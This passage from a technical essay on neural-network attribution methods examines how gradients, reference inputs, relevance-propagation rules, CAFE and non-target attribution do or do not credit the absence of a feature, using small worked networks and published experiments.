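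In this network, q gets credit in proportion to how often it occurs in the references. If half of them contain it at full strength, it gets half of what its absence contributes. The missing teapot gets zero credit however many references contain one, because teapots never affect the score. But a rare feature gets very little credit. If the references come equally from 1,000 classes and only one class has the spaniel's snout, the snout's absence gets at most a thousandth of the full amount, even if that absence is what separates the setter from its closest competitor.

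Averaging the scores can give a different result from averaging the references. The average of a setter and a spaniel is (0.5, 0.5), where q's detector is still inactive. With that single reference, p gets 0.5 and q gets 0. The mean of a dataset is a common reference, and it can hide an absence in the same way if it does not cross a threshold that real spaniels would cross. Summarising the background data can have a similar effect. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares backgrounds of randomly selected examples with backgrounds that replace groups of examples with cluster summaries. It argues that the two do not necessarily estimate the same Shapley values, because a different background defines a different quantity.

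Background references work well for DNA, where every position has a separate input for each letter. Shrikumar and colleagues used a reference containing the expected frequencies of the letters, 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. In some experiments they instead averaged over shuffled versions of the sequence. Suppose a T at one position would lower a linear score by 4, while the other letters would have no effect. If the sequence has an A there, the input for T is 0.3 below its reference value, so its attribution is (−4) × (−0.3) = 1.2. The method thus credits the absence of T specifically, and nobody had to guess in advance that T mattered.

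### Concepts without fixed pixels

In a photograph, no input corresponds to "spaniel's snout", and the green-pixel network shows a mild form of this problem. Its images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and the network treats every position alike. If the references have a green pixel in random places, each position receives about a thousandth of the credit for its absence, and the heatmap shows a faint haze. Adding up the scores in the green colour channel would still recover the total, but a photograph has no equivalent channel for snouts.

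Two concepts can also occupy the same pixels. Let s describe a patch in the middle of the picture, with s = 1 for a setter's snout, s = −1 for a spaniel's, and s = 0 for neither. The two-feature network then becomes

y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(−s − 0.5)

With a spaniel as the reference, y rises from −1 to 1, and the patch gets the whole difference of 2. Half of this comes from the setter's snout and half from the lack of a spaniel's snout, but the heatmap gives the patch a single number. The explanation therefore does not show the absence, even though the scores are complete and the reference contains the missing feature.

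The inputs between the reference and the photograph add to the uncertainty. Integrated Gradients gradually blends one dog's image into the other's, and computing Shapley values requires images with some pixels from each. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that Shapley scores may contain artefacts because some of these combinations look nothing like the training data. Martino and Tschiatschek describe a similar concern about straight paths, which can pass through regions where gradients are unreliable.

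A reference can also contain the right pixel values without containing the right concept. Morasso and colleagues list several references that earlier researchers tried, including the "max distance" image, which sets each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. For the input (1, 0), with values between 0 and 1, the reference is (0, 1), and the absence of q gets full credit. For a photograph of a setter, the reference is something like a colour negative, which is unlikely to include a spaniel's snout.

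### The reference hidden in the input coding

Adding a constant to every pixel value changes the heatmaps of gradient times input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* finds that it also changes those of Integrated Gradients when the reference is all zeros. The paper compares two networks, one given handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other given them with values from −1 to 0. When the reference is instead a black image, which is all 0s for the first network and all −1s for the second, Integrated Gradients produces the same heatmap for both.

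The shift changes what a reference of zeros represents. Zero is the black background in the first network, but in the second, black is −1 and the white pen stroke is 0, so a reference of zeros is an image covered in ink. A blank spot differs from that image, so it can get credit if ink there would have lowered the score. The same happens in the two-feature network. If −1 stands for the absence of q and 0 for its presence, a reference of zeros means (0, 1) in the old coding, and Integrated Gradients gives q a score of 1 instead of 0.

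*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* treats such changes as failures, because the model's behaviour has not changed. It also shows that adding a checkerboard pattern to every image changes the heatmaps for both references it tried with Integrated Gradients, including the uniform black one. A supporter of reference inputs can answer that the reference should have received the same pattern. The difference between input and reference would then stay the same at every pixel, and so would the scores. This answer works only if the user knows how the programmer coded the images. Many image models subtract the average colour during preprocessing, so zero stands for the average colour, not black.

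Some networks receive each colour together with its complement. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) code a pixel as [r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]. Their networks multiply the input by weights that depend on it, and the explanation for each input value is its contribution to the resulting sum. A black pixel coded with three channels is [0, 0, 0] and cannot contribute, but the extra channels make it [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1], so it can contribute. Böhle and colleagues added these channels partly to reduce a bias towards bright regions, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) keeps the coding. *B-cosification* (2024) shows that after the usual subtraction of the mean, the complementary channels are the original ones with the opposite sign.

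A complementary channel turns an absence into a positive input, which even gradient times input can score. But the amount of credit then depends on which channel the network happens to use. Let r = 1 − q be the complement of q. For any t between 0 and 1, the unit

ReLU(p − (1 − t)q + t r − t)

is the same as ReLU(p − q) on every valid input. On a setter, with p = 1, q = 0 and r = 1, gradient times input gives r a score of t. Two networks that respond identically to every photograph could therefore give the same absence full credit or none. For photographs, moreover, the complement of a colour channel records only how dark a pixel is in that colour, and a missing snout may leave behind grass, sky or another dog's snout.

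## The view that the backward rules should be changed

A gradient stops at every closed gate, but researchers have designed many other backward rules that an explanation can use instead. On this view, absent features get no credit because the gradient's rule is a poor one, and a better rule could credit them without a carefully chosen reference input.

### Passing the score back in shares

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each unit then divides its share, called its relevance, among its own inputs, and this continues down to the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare relevance to the current in an electrical circuit, where everything that flows into a junction also flows out. The relevance of the pixels therefore adds up to the class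 score, a property called conservation.

The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its pre-activation:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

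The alpha-beta rule avoids most of this instability by dividing the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁻) × Rⱼ

The superscripts stand for the sizes of the positive and negative contributions, and α − β = 1. A typical choice is α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, which gives the positive-only rule, or z⁺ rule.

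The unit ReLU(p − 0.2q), in which q is a weak inhibitor, outputs 0.8 on (1, 1) and 1 on (1, 0). The three rules give the following explanations of these outputs.

| Rule | p on (1, 1) | q on (1, 1) | p on (1, 0) | q on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Positive-only | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When q is present, the basic rule gives it a score equal to the amount by which it lowers the output. The alpha-beta rule exaggerates this amount, because a unit's only inhibitor gets −β times the unit's relevance, however small its weight. If the weight of q were −0.01, its score would be −0.99. The positive-only rule leaves out negative weights, so it gives q a score of zero even when q is present and the gate is open.

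When q is absent, all three rules give it zero because every numerator contains xᵢ. The same is true of any pixel or hidden unit whose value is zero. Montavon and colleagues likewise describe a feature as relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. The alpha-beta rule gives p a score of 2 on (1, 0) because there are no negative contributions to subtract, so conservation fails and the total is wrong. The extra relevance is not credit for the missing inhibitor, since p would also score 2 in ReLU(p), a unit with no inhibitor.

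### A rule for pixels with limits

These rules began as heuristics. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) looked for a way to derive them. For each unit, the method finds a root point, an input at which the unit's relevance would be zero. Each input to the unit then gets relevance equal to its weight times its difference from the root point. Different assumptions about which inputs are possible lead to different root points, and so to different rules.

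Suppose that pixel values range from l to h, where l ≤ 0 ≤ h. Take an active first-layer unit whose relevance R equals its activation and whose bias is zero or negative. The derivation then has four steps.

1. Find the corner c of the input space that is worst for the unit. Each pixel with a positive weight takes its lowest value there, and each pixel with a negative weight takes its highest. The pre-activation at c is zero or below.
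2. Move in a straight line from the actual input x towards c. The pre-activation reaches zero after some fraction t of the distance, and this point is the root.
3. Pixel i has changed by t(xᵢ − cᵢ), so its relevance is t × wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ).
4. The pre-activation has fallen by R in total, which means that t = R / Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − cₖ).

Let w⁺ be the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let w⁻ be the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Then wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ) is the same as xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻, and the rule is

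Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖ − lₖwₖ⁺ − hₖwₖ⁻) × R

For ReLU(p − q) on (1, 0), with bounds of 0 and 1, the numerators are

p: 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1

q: 0 × (−1) − 0 × 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The output is 1, so p and q get 0.5 each. The feature q gets positive credit even though its value is zero, which means that a black pixel in a photograph can support a class. This credit is half of what the absence of q contributes, because p and the absence of q each contribute 1, but conservation requires their credits to sum to the output of 1.

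The corner works like a reference input. In this example it is (0, 1), and Integrated Gradients with that reference also gives p and q 0.5 each. The rule's advantage is that the weights determine the corner, so nobody has to suspect in advance that q matters. However, each unit has its own corner, which need not resemble any real image. The restriction on the bias also matters because, when q = 0, the rule gives q a score of 2 for the unit ReLU(2 − q), although adding q would lower the output only from 2 to 1.

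Montavon and colleagues tested the bounded-pixel rule on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with 400 hidden units learned to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Black pixels had the value −0.5 and white pixels 1.5. The heatmaps were somewhat blurred but covered the whole digit and aligned well with it. Some of the blur may be relevance assigned to the empty background, because with these pixel values the rule gives a black pixel relevance from every active unit that connects to it with a negative weight.

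The same derivation explains why the positive-only rule gives inhibiting inputs no relevance. The output of a ReLU is never below zero but has no upper limit, so a hidden layer has no worst corner. The search for a root therefore moves only the supporting inputs towards zero and leaves the inhibiting inputs at their actual values. An input whose value is the same at the root gets no relevance. Montavon and colleagues use the bounded-pixel rule for the first layer and the positive-only rule above it.

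This combination of rules gives the absent feature q no credit in the two-feature network, y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5). On (1, 0), the class score of 1 goes entirely to the detector for p. The detector for q has an activation of 0 and a negative outgoing weight, and the positive-only rule assigns it a relevance of 0 for either reason. The bounded-pixel rule then multiplies the fraction for q by that 0. It can therefore credit a dark pixel for keeping an active unit active, but not for keeping a detector off.

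*Cost-Sensitive Feature-Value Acquisition Using Feature Relevance* (Kärkkäinen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) applies these rules to values that are unknown instead of absent. It uses them to choose the next question or medical test for a patient. The method fills in unknown values with averages from the training data, propagates relevance, and picks the unknown feature with the most relevance for its cost. A class might have a low score because a feature is unknown, and that feature would then receive little relevance, so a second version of the method starts with a relevance of 1 at each class in turn. This helps when the class score is low, but a hidden detector with an activation of 0 still receives no relevance.

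### Effects that cancel

Other rules are meant to recover the contribution of an inhibitor that is present but has switched a unit off, as q does in ReLU(p − 2q) when p and q are both 1. Comparing the unit's activation with its activation on an all-zeros reference input doesn't help, because both are 0.

DeepLIFT has an optional rule for this case, RevealCancel. It separates the inputs that raise the pre-activation from those that lower it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the calculation for the positive part as an average of its effect before and after the negative part has been added. If z₀ is the pre-activation on the reference and Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the positive and negative changes, the effect of the positive part is

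½ [ReLU(z₀ + Δ⁺) − ReLU(z₀)] + ½ [ReLU(z₀ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − ReLU(z₀ + Δ⁻)]

and the effect of the negative part has the same form with the two changes swapped. For ReLU(p − 2q), z₀ = 0, Δ⁺ = 1 and Δ⁻ = −2. On its own, p would raise the output by 1, but it has no effect once q is present, so its score is 0.5. By the same reasoning, q gets −0.5. The scores still add up to the output of 0, but they now show a conflict.

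Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule with the example of a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With a reference of zeros, the simpler Rescale rule assigns the entire score to the smaller input, even though both matter. On the input (2, 1), Rescale gives i₁ a score of 0 and i₂ a score of 1, while RevealCancel gives each of them 0.5.

Positive and negative effects can cancel again further along the network. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that keeps them separate all the way to the output. Its example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature would usually lower the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. An explanation that gives both facts a score of zero would hide this reasoning.

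CAFE gives each feature a positive score and a negative score. It uses three rules to calculate them forward from the input instead of backward from the output.

- At the input, a feature's score is its difference from the reference. An increase goes into the positive score and a decrease into the negative one.
- At a linear layer, a positive weight keeps the two scores in place and a negative weight swaps them, and both scale with the size of the weight. Biases have their own pair of scores.
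- At an activation function, the method adds up all the positive effects and all the negative effects on the unit. It works out how far the activation actually moved, and how far it could have moved if the opposing effects had not cancelled. A setting between 0 and 1, the conflict sensitivity, controls how much of the cancelled effect to include.

For ReLU(p − 2q) at (1, 1), with the sensitivity set to 1 and a reference of zeros, CAFE gives p a positive score of 1 and q a negative score of 1. The score for q matches the effect of removing it, which would raise the output from 0 to 1.

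The main example in the paper is a network for XNOR, a function that is 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

On (1, 1), both hidden units have a pre-activation of 0, and the output of 1 comes from the bias. Dejl and colleagues report that gradient times input, relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and both DeepLIFT rules all score the two features zero when the reference is (0, 0). RevealCancel finds opposing effects at each hidden unit, but x₁ gets 0.5 at one unit and −0.5 at the other, and these cancel at the output.

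CAFE starts with a positive score of 1 for each feature. At the first hidden unit, x₁ pushes up by 1 and x₂ pushes down by 1. The activation does not change, but x₁ alone would have raised it by 1, so both effects keep their full size. At the second unit, the effects are reversed. Both units have an outgoing weight of −1, which flips the signs. Each feature ends with scores of +1 and −1, and the bias ends with +1. x₁ gets its +1 because it keeps x₂ from activating the second unit. Its −1 reflects that it would activate the first unit if x₂ were absent.

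Dejl and colleagues also tested CAFE on artificial data in which some features cancel others. For a ReLU network with two ordinary and two cancelling features, CAFE's error relative to the expected scores was 0.35 at full conflict sensitivity. The best of the other methods, a sampling estimate of Shapley values, had an error of 1.59, and gradient times input had 3.27. With the sensitivity at 0, CAFE's error was also 3.27, so the improvement came from including cancelled effects. They left out RevealCancel because its software was incompatible with theirs. On real data, CAFE generally predicted the models' behaviour better at intermediate settings than at full sensitivity. Conflicts in the artificial data arise only when a cancelling feature is present, so that experiment does not test whether CAFE can credit an absent feature.

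XNOR on (0, 0) is such a test. The output is 1, and adding either feature alone would lower it to 0, so each absence contributes 1. But if the reference is also (0, 0), the input rule gives both features a score of 0. The later rules only transform these scores, so the features end with 0 and the bias with +1. This follows from missingness, a property that Dejl and colleagues prove and consider desirable, which requires missing features to have a score of 0. If the reference is (1, 0), x₁ gets a score of 1, but this credit comes from the choice of reference, as it does for Integrated Gradients.

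### Credit left in the biases

The bias score of 1 on (0, 0) has some justification, because the bias is the source of positive activation in that network, as it is in ReLU(1 − s). When s is absent, the bias is the only nonzero term in that unit's pre-activation. A version of the basic rule that includes the bias in the denominator would therefore assign all the relevance to the bias, and none would reach an input.

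The bias score therefore contains credit for absences, but it doesn't identify those absences. When s and t are both missing, ReLU(1 − s), ReLU(1 − t) and a unit that always outputs 1 all have the same bias score. Dejl and colleagues mention an earlier method that shares the effects of biases among the input features, but they chose to report these effects separately so that users can see when biases, rather than features, drive a prediction.

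DeepLIFT never assigns importance to a bias, since the bias is the same on the input and on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues compare it with gradient times input on the function ReLU(x − 10). When x is 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT assigns the whole 0.1 to x.

CAFE sets all biases to zero when it calculates reference activations, so a bias can receive credit even when the reference contains the missing feature. In the two-feature network, if the input is (1, 0) and the reference is (1, 1), the detector for q has a reference activation of 1 rather than 0.5. Both the removal of q and the bias of −0.5 help switch the detector off, and CAFE divides the credit between them in proportion to their sizes, 1 and 0.5. The final scores are 4/3 for q and 2/3 for the bias, although the absence of q contributes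 1.

In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, this leftover credit at least has a location. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact with a network that predicts how well a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. The network's input is a three-dimensional grid of atom densities, 24 ångströms on each side. Much of the grid is empty, and the empty parts represent the surrounding water. The basic rule fails in those parts because it divides by pre-activations of zero.

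Hochuli and colleagues' rule redistributes the relevance that falls on such "dead" units among the other units in the layer, in proportion to their pre-activations, so the total is preserved. The method also records how much relevance it moved and from where. More than 99% of the dead units were in the first layer, so the recorded relevance could be mapped onto the empty parts of the grid. Since the basic rule assigns no relevance to a unit with zero activation, this relevance probably fell on units that a positive bias keeps active where there are no atoms.

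For one drug bound to an HIV protein, the empty space just outside the binding site had negative relevance, and space further away had positive relevance. Hochuli and colleagues took this to mean that the network would give a higher score if something filled the nearby space, and noted that some known drugs extend into it. This interpretation is plausible but does not follow from the rule. Negative relevance shows that the current activity at a location lowers the score, but an added atom could weaken or strengthen that activity. The map also doesn't show which of the 35 atom types is missing.

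### Signed paths

The gradient adds up a feature's supporting and opposing paths, so a feature with both can appear unimportant. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates them by treating the backward pass as a game between two players that starts at the output. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to a unit in the layer below, and crossing a negative weight gives the turn to the opponent. Paths with an even number of negative weights therefore end with the first player, and the rest end with the second. Each feature gets two non-negative numbers, the total weight of the paths that end with each player, and the gradient is their difference. A variant of the game produces the alpha-beta rule.

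The earlier network in which q also slightly excites the first unit is a useful test:

y = ReLU(p + 0.5q) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5)

On (1, 1), the game assigns q 0.5 of support and 2 of opposition, while the gradient gives just the single value −1.5. On (1, 0), the game assigns q 0.5 of support and no opposition, even though adding q would lower the score.

The opposition disappears because players stop at closed gates. Continuing at a unit is worth the unit's pre-activation, and stopping is worth 0. At the detector for q, continuing would be worth −0.5, so the player stops. *Playing the Network Backward* counts paths through closed gates as possible, but gives them zero probability when both players play optimally. Keeping track of signs therefore does not recover an inhibitor whose detector is off.

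The framework has an optional soft gate that would change this result. The gate adds random noise to the pre-activation, and the player continues if the noisy value is positive. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the detector for q would let about 31% of the signal through. If both hidden units had this gate, q would get 0.42 of support and 0.62 of opposition on (1, 0), a difference of −0.20, which has the correct sign. However, the soft gate explains a smoothed version of the network. It is also least effective for reliable detectors, because a unit with a pre-activation of −3 would pass only about 0.1% of the signal. The paper presents the option as a way to make explanations smoother, not to find absent features.

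One of the new rules placed attribution inside the object's outline more accurately than any existing method in the comparison, scoring 0.711 on a vision transformer against 0.644 for the best existing method. Crediting the absence of a snout cannot raise a method's score on this kind of benchmark, because a missing snout has no outline.

### When the input is zero and its detector is off

When the two-feature network is given the input (1, 0), its weights and biases are enough to work out that adding q would lower the score by 1. The usual rules lose this information when they multiply by an activation of zero.

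A rule could avoid that multiplication by extending bounds to hidden units. Since q is at most 1, its detector is at most 0.5. Applying the bounded-pixel formula to the class score, with 0.5 as the detector's upper limit, gives both detectors a numerator of 1 and therefore a relevance of 0.5 each. The inactive detector now has relevance to pass down. Since nothing activated it, the rule could not divide that relevance according to what activated the detector, as the usual rules do. It would have to divide it according to how much each input could still add. Only q could add anything here, so it gets 0.5.

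This works because the detector has one input and a known maximum. The rule can fail even with two inputs. In the earlier example y = p − ReLU(q + r − 1), it gives q and r 0.25 each when p is 1 and the other two are absent, although adding either of them alone would not change the score.

A real snout detector depends on thousands of pixels through several layers, and many of the units in between are also inactive. At each of these units, the rule would have to assume which missing inputs could have activated it and how strongly. Assumptions that are reasonable for each unit separately may require the same pixel to be both light and dark, so the result could be a pattern that no photograph contains. The rule would also credit the absence of every feature whose detector has a negative path to the score, and conservation would spread a fixed total over all of them. Finding out how strongly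 the detector responds to an actual snout, and whether the setter score then falls, requires running the network on an image that contains a snout.

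## The view that attribution should be run on inputs that contain the missing feature

Hesse and colleagues propose running an ordinary attribution method on photographs that contain spaniel snouts, which are easy to find because the network's training set contains spaniels as well as setters. The user still explains the setter score. The snout's detector is active on these photographs, so if the snout lowers the setter score, its pixels can receive a negative attribution. The backward rules and the reference input do not change.

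Target attribution is attribution for a class on an input of that class, and non-target attribution is attribution for the same class on an input of another class. The argument for non-target attribution is that any one image contains only some of the concepts that affect a class. Most images of the class contain its supporting concepts, but its inhibitory concepts are typically missing from them, so adding more images of the class would not help. A varied collection of other images should include each inhibitory concept in at least one image.

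The choice of image to explain matters. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) compute attributions for several classes on the same image. They argue that explaining a single class score highlights irrelevant features along with important ones, and that comparing classes improved 18 attribution methods by up to a factor of two on common benchmarks. On a photograph of a setter, such a comparison could show that the setter's snout counts against the class "spaniel", but not that a spaniel's snout counts against "setter", because the photograph has no spaniel's snout.

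### The two-feature network on a spaniel

In the two-feature network, y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5), the spaniel is the input (0, 1) and its setter score is −1. The detector for q has a pre-activation of 0.5, so its gate is open and the gradient for q is −2. Gradient times input therefore gives

q: 1 × (−2) = −2

As on (1, 1), the sign is right but the size is double the actual effect of q, which lowers the score by 1.

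Integrated Gradients gives q a score of the right size. With a reference of zeros, the path consists of the points (0, α). The gradient for q is 0 while α is below 0.5 and −2 after that, so it averages −1 and q's score is −1.

The bias of −0.5 in q's detector causes the disagreement. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that the two methods agree, with a reference of zeros, for any network f that satisfies

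f(αx) = α f(x) for every α ≥ 0

A ReLU network without biases has this property. Shrinking the input toward zero scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so no gate opens or closes along the way. The gradient therefore stays constant, and averaging it changes nothing. If the detector in the example had no bias, both methods would correctly give q an attribution of −2, since q would then lower the score by 2.

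With its sign reversed, the −1 from Integrated Gradients equals what the snout's absence contributes to the setter's score.

### Units that are shut off

On a spaniel, attribution for the hidden unit ReLU(p − q) still misses q, because the snout shuts the unit off. Applying gradient times input to the pre-activation, p − q, solves this by giving q a score of −1.

Explaining a unit's pre-activation removes only that unit's ReLU, not those in earlier layers. Suppose the setter score is 3 ReLU(p − q). The hidden unit is inactive on the spaniel and along the whole path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give q an attribution of zero. This is correct for the spaniel, whose setter score would be 0 with or without the snout, but on a setter the snout's absence adds 3 to the score. To discover this from the spaniel, the user would have to pick the right hidden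 unit from the thousands in a large classifier, explain its pre-activation, and separately establish that it supports the setter class.

### Searching for inputs that minimise a unit

Feature visualisation usually looks for inputs that activate a hidden unit as strongly as possible. For the pre-activation p − q, with both features between 0 and 1, the result is p = 1 and q = 0. A picture of this input would show a setter's snout and no spaniel's snout. It would also lack unrelated things, such as a teapot, so a viewer could not tell which absence mattered.

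Hesse and colleagues therefore also search for the input that makes the pre-activation z as low as possible:

x̂ = argminₓ z(x)

For p − q, the minimum is at (0, 1), where only the inhibitory feature is present. Searching for the minimum after the ReLU would fail, because the output is 0 for every input with q at least as large as p, including an empty image. The user can generate an image by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels. They can also slide a window over real photographs and keep the patches with the lowest pre-activations, as Hesse and colleagues do for large image classifiers.

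A unit's value can be low because nothing excites it rather than because a feature inhibits it. For example, the pre-activation p − 0.5 reaches its minimum of −0.5 on an empty image, and no feature can lower it further. The minimum therefore has to be compared with the value on a neutral input. Otherwise, a unit that merely lacks excitation can look the same as an inhibited unit with an equally low minimum.

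The search can suggest which concepts suppress a unit, and non-target attribution can then locate them in a photograph. Neither computation is new. Adversarial attacks make small changes to an image to fool a classifier, and some already use the gradient of a class that the image does not belong to. Hesse and colleagues present their contribution as recognising that these computations can explain encoded absences.

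Neuroscientists have done a similar search. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, then used the networks to find the images that activate each neuron most and least. Many neurons fired at an elevated rate even when the monkey saw a grey screen, and particular features reduced that rate. A neuron that was silent at baseline could not show this reduction, because firing rates, like ReLU outputs, cannot be negative.

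### A motion detector with known weights

To test both techniques where the right answer was certain, Hesse and colleagues built a small network that imitates the fly's motion circuit. Its input is two consecutive frames of a video. The first layer has two channels, which compare neighbouring pixels across the frames. One responds to motion from left to right and the other to motion from right to left, and a ReLU follows each. The second layer combines the channels into two outputs, which the network averages over the image. There are no biases. If L and R are the average activations of the two channels, the outputs are

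output 1 = L − R

output 2 = 0.5L + 0.5R

The first output encodes the presence of left-to-right motion and the absence of right-to-left motion. The second responds to motion in both directions.

The test used two sequences, one with motion from left to right and one with motion in both directions. Target attribution for the first output used the left-to-right sequence. Integrated Gradients highlighted the left-to-right motion but did not show that the opposite motion mattered. The patch that activated this output most strongly also showed only left-to-right motion. Both techniques faithfully represented the second output, which does not encode an absence.

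For non-target attribution, Hesse and colleagues computed attribution for the first output on the sequence with motion in both directions. The right-to-left motion now had negative attribution, consistent with its weight of −1. The patch that activated the output least also showed right-to-left motion. They used the second output to check for false alarms. Its lowest activation was zero, so the search correctly found no inhibition, and its attribution on the left-to-right sequence was positive.

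### The network that looked for a green pixel

The motion detector's designers chose its weights, so it is not evidence that training produces the same arrangement. To test this, Hesse and colleagues trained the green-pixel network described earlier. They generated 20,000 training images, each with 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue, and added one green pixel to half of them. The number of other pixels followed the same distribution in both classes, so only the green pixel distinguished them.

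The network has two layers with two channels each and, like the motion detector, no biases. Each layer processes every pixel separately, and the network averages the results over the image. Training sometimes failed, probably because the network is so small. Hesse and colleagues therefore trained it five times and reported the best run.

The output for "no green pixel" was positive on images without a green pixel and negative on images with one. Target attribution for this output had missed the green pixel, but when Hesse and colleagues explained the same output on an image with a green pixel, that pixel received negative attribution. The patches with the lowest activation for this output also contained green.

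The learned weights confirm this explanation. One hidden channel responds to green and the other to red and blue. The "no green pixel" output has a negative weight from the green channel and a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel, which supplies the activation that a green pixel can reduce. Hesse and colleagues had described this same arrangement in theory.

More surprisingly, non-target attribution also showed that red and blue pixels had negative attribution for the output "green pixel" on images without a green pixel. The second-layer weights for the two outputs have opposite signs, so the "green pixel" output partly detects the absence of other colours, although those colours carry no information about the class. This may be because the network has no biases. Every image contains about ten other pixels, so they can provide a nearly constant negative term that keeps the output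 below zero until a green pixel appears. An encoded absence can therefore affect an output without being evidence about the class.

Hesse and colleagues compared these results with a counterfactual method that swaps patches between two images until the prediction changes. The method correctly identified the green pixel but did not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence in one class, its absence in the other, or both. The signs of the attributions for the two outputs do show this.

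By the 2021 proof, gradient times input would have given the same scores as Integrated Gradients in these maps, because both networks lack biases and Hesse and colleagues used a reference of zeros. The networks are also favourable cases because the sequence with motion both ways contains the supporting motion as well as the inhibitory one, and the images with a green pixel also contain red and blue pixels. These inputs are more like a setter photograph with a spaniel's snout added, (1, 1), than a photograph of a spaniel, (0, 1).

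### Adding the missing concept to the original input

A negative attribution could have causes other than an encoded absence, so Hesse and colleagues added a control. They took an input from the class that seemed to rely on the absence and computed its target attribution before and after inserting the missing concept. For the motion detector, for example, they added right-to-left motion to the left-to-right sequence. The original inputs had no strong regions of negative attribution, but inserting the missing concepts produced them.

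They also measured the effect over many images, using the green-pixel network and a classifier of skin lesions. In the classifier's training data, only images of benign lesions contained a coloured patch, so its absence could be evidence for "malignant". The table gives the average output for the class that relies on the absence, and the average amount of negative attribution. In the last column of inputs, a patch found by minimisation replaces the concept the experimenters had put into the training data.

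| Network | Measure | Original input | Known concept added | Suppressing patch added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green pixel | Output | 0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Green pixel | Negative attribution | 0 | 10.44 | 10.43 |
| Skin lesions | Output | −0.06 | −0.73 | −0.98 |
| Skin lesions | Negative attribution | 926.55 | 1,469.09 | 1,501.5 |

The fall in the outputs is the most direct evidence, because it matches the definition of an encoded absence. The attributions are consistent with it, but the pattern is much less clear for skin lesions than for green pixels. The unaltered images of malignant lesions already had an average negative attribution of 926.55, and adding the coloured patch increased it by almost 60%. Someone who saw only the negative scores on one of these images could easily mistake the background for an inhibitory concept.

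An inserted patch can also attract attribution because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and then added a translucent watermark to the test images. In one training set the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, in another it was equally common on both animals, and in a third it never appeared. With all five attribution methods tested, the watermarked area received about twice the attribution of an average pixel, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's relative attribution, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common on both animals in training explained at most 3%.

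Clark and colleagues used absolute values, so their experiment does not test whether negative signs are reliable. It does weaken the part of the insertion control that depends on the amount of attribution, since a conspicuous patch might increase both positive and negative scores. An equally conspicuous patch that leaves the output unchanged would be a useful addition. If it produced as much negative attribution as the coloured patch, the increase would be weak evidence of inhibition.

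### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Adding a snout to a setter creates an input with evidence both for and against the class. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) propose studying inhibition through images of this kind. A maximally tense image strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same feature of a network. They argue that standard tools do not transfer directly to inhibition because the ReLU treats excitation and inhibition differently.

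The pre-activation p − q shows why tension is informative. Both the pre-activation and the unit's output are 0 at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). Neither input is active at (0, 0), while at (1, 1) an excitation of 1 and an inhibition of 1 cancel, and attribution for the pre-activation separates them into scores of 1 and −1. The pre-activation is lowest at (0, 1), so a search for the minimum would choose an image with the inhibitor alone. A tense image also includes what the inhibitor acts against, which is closer to the situation in a photograph of a setter.

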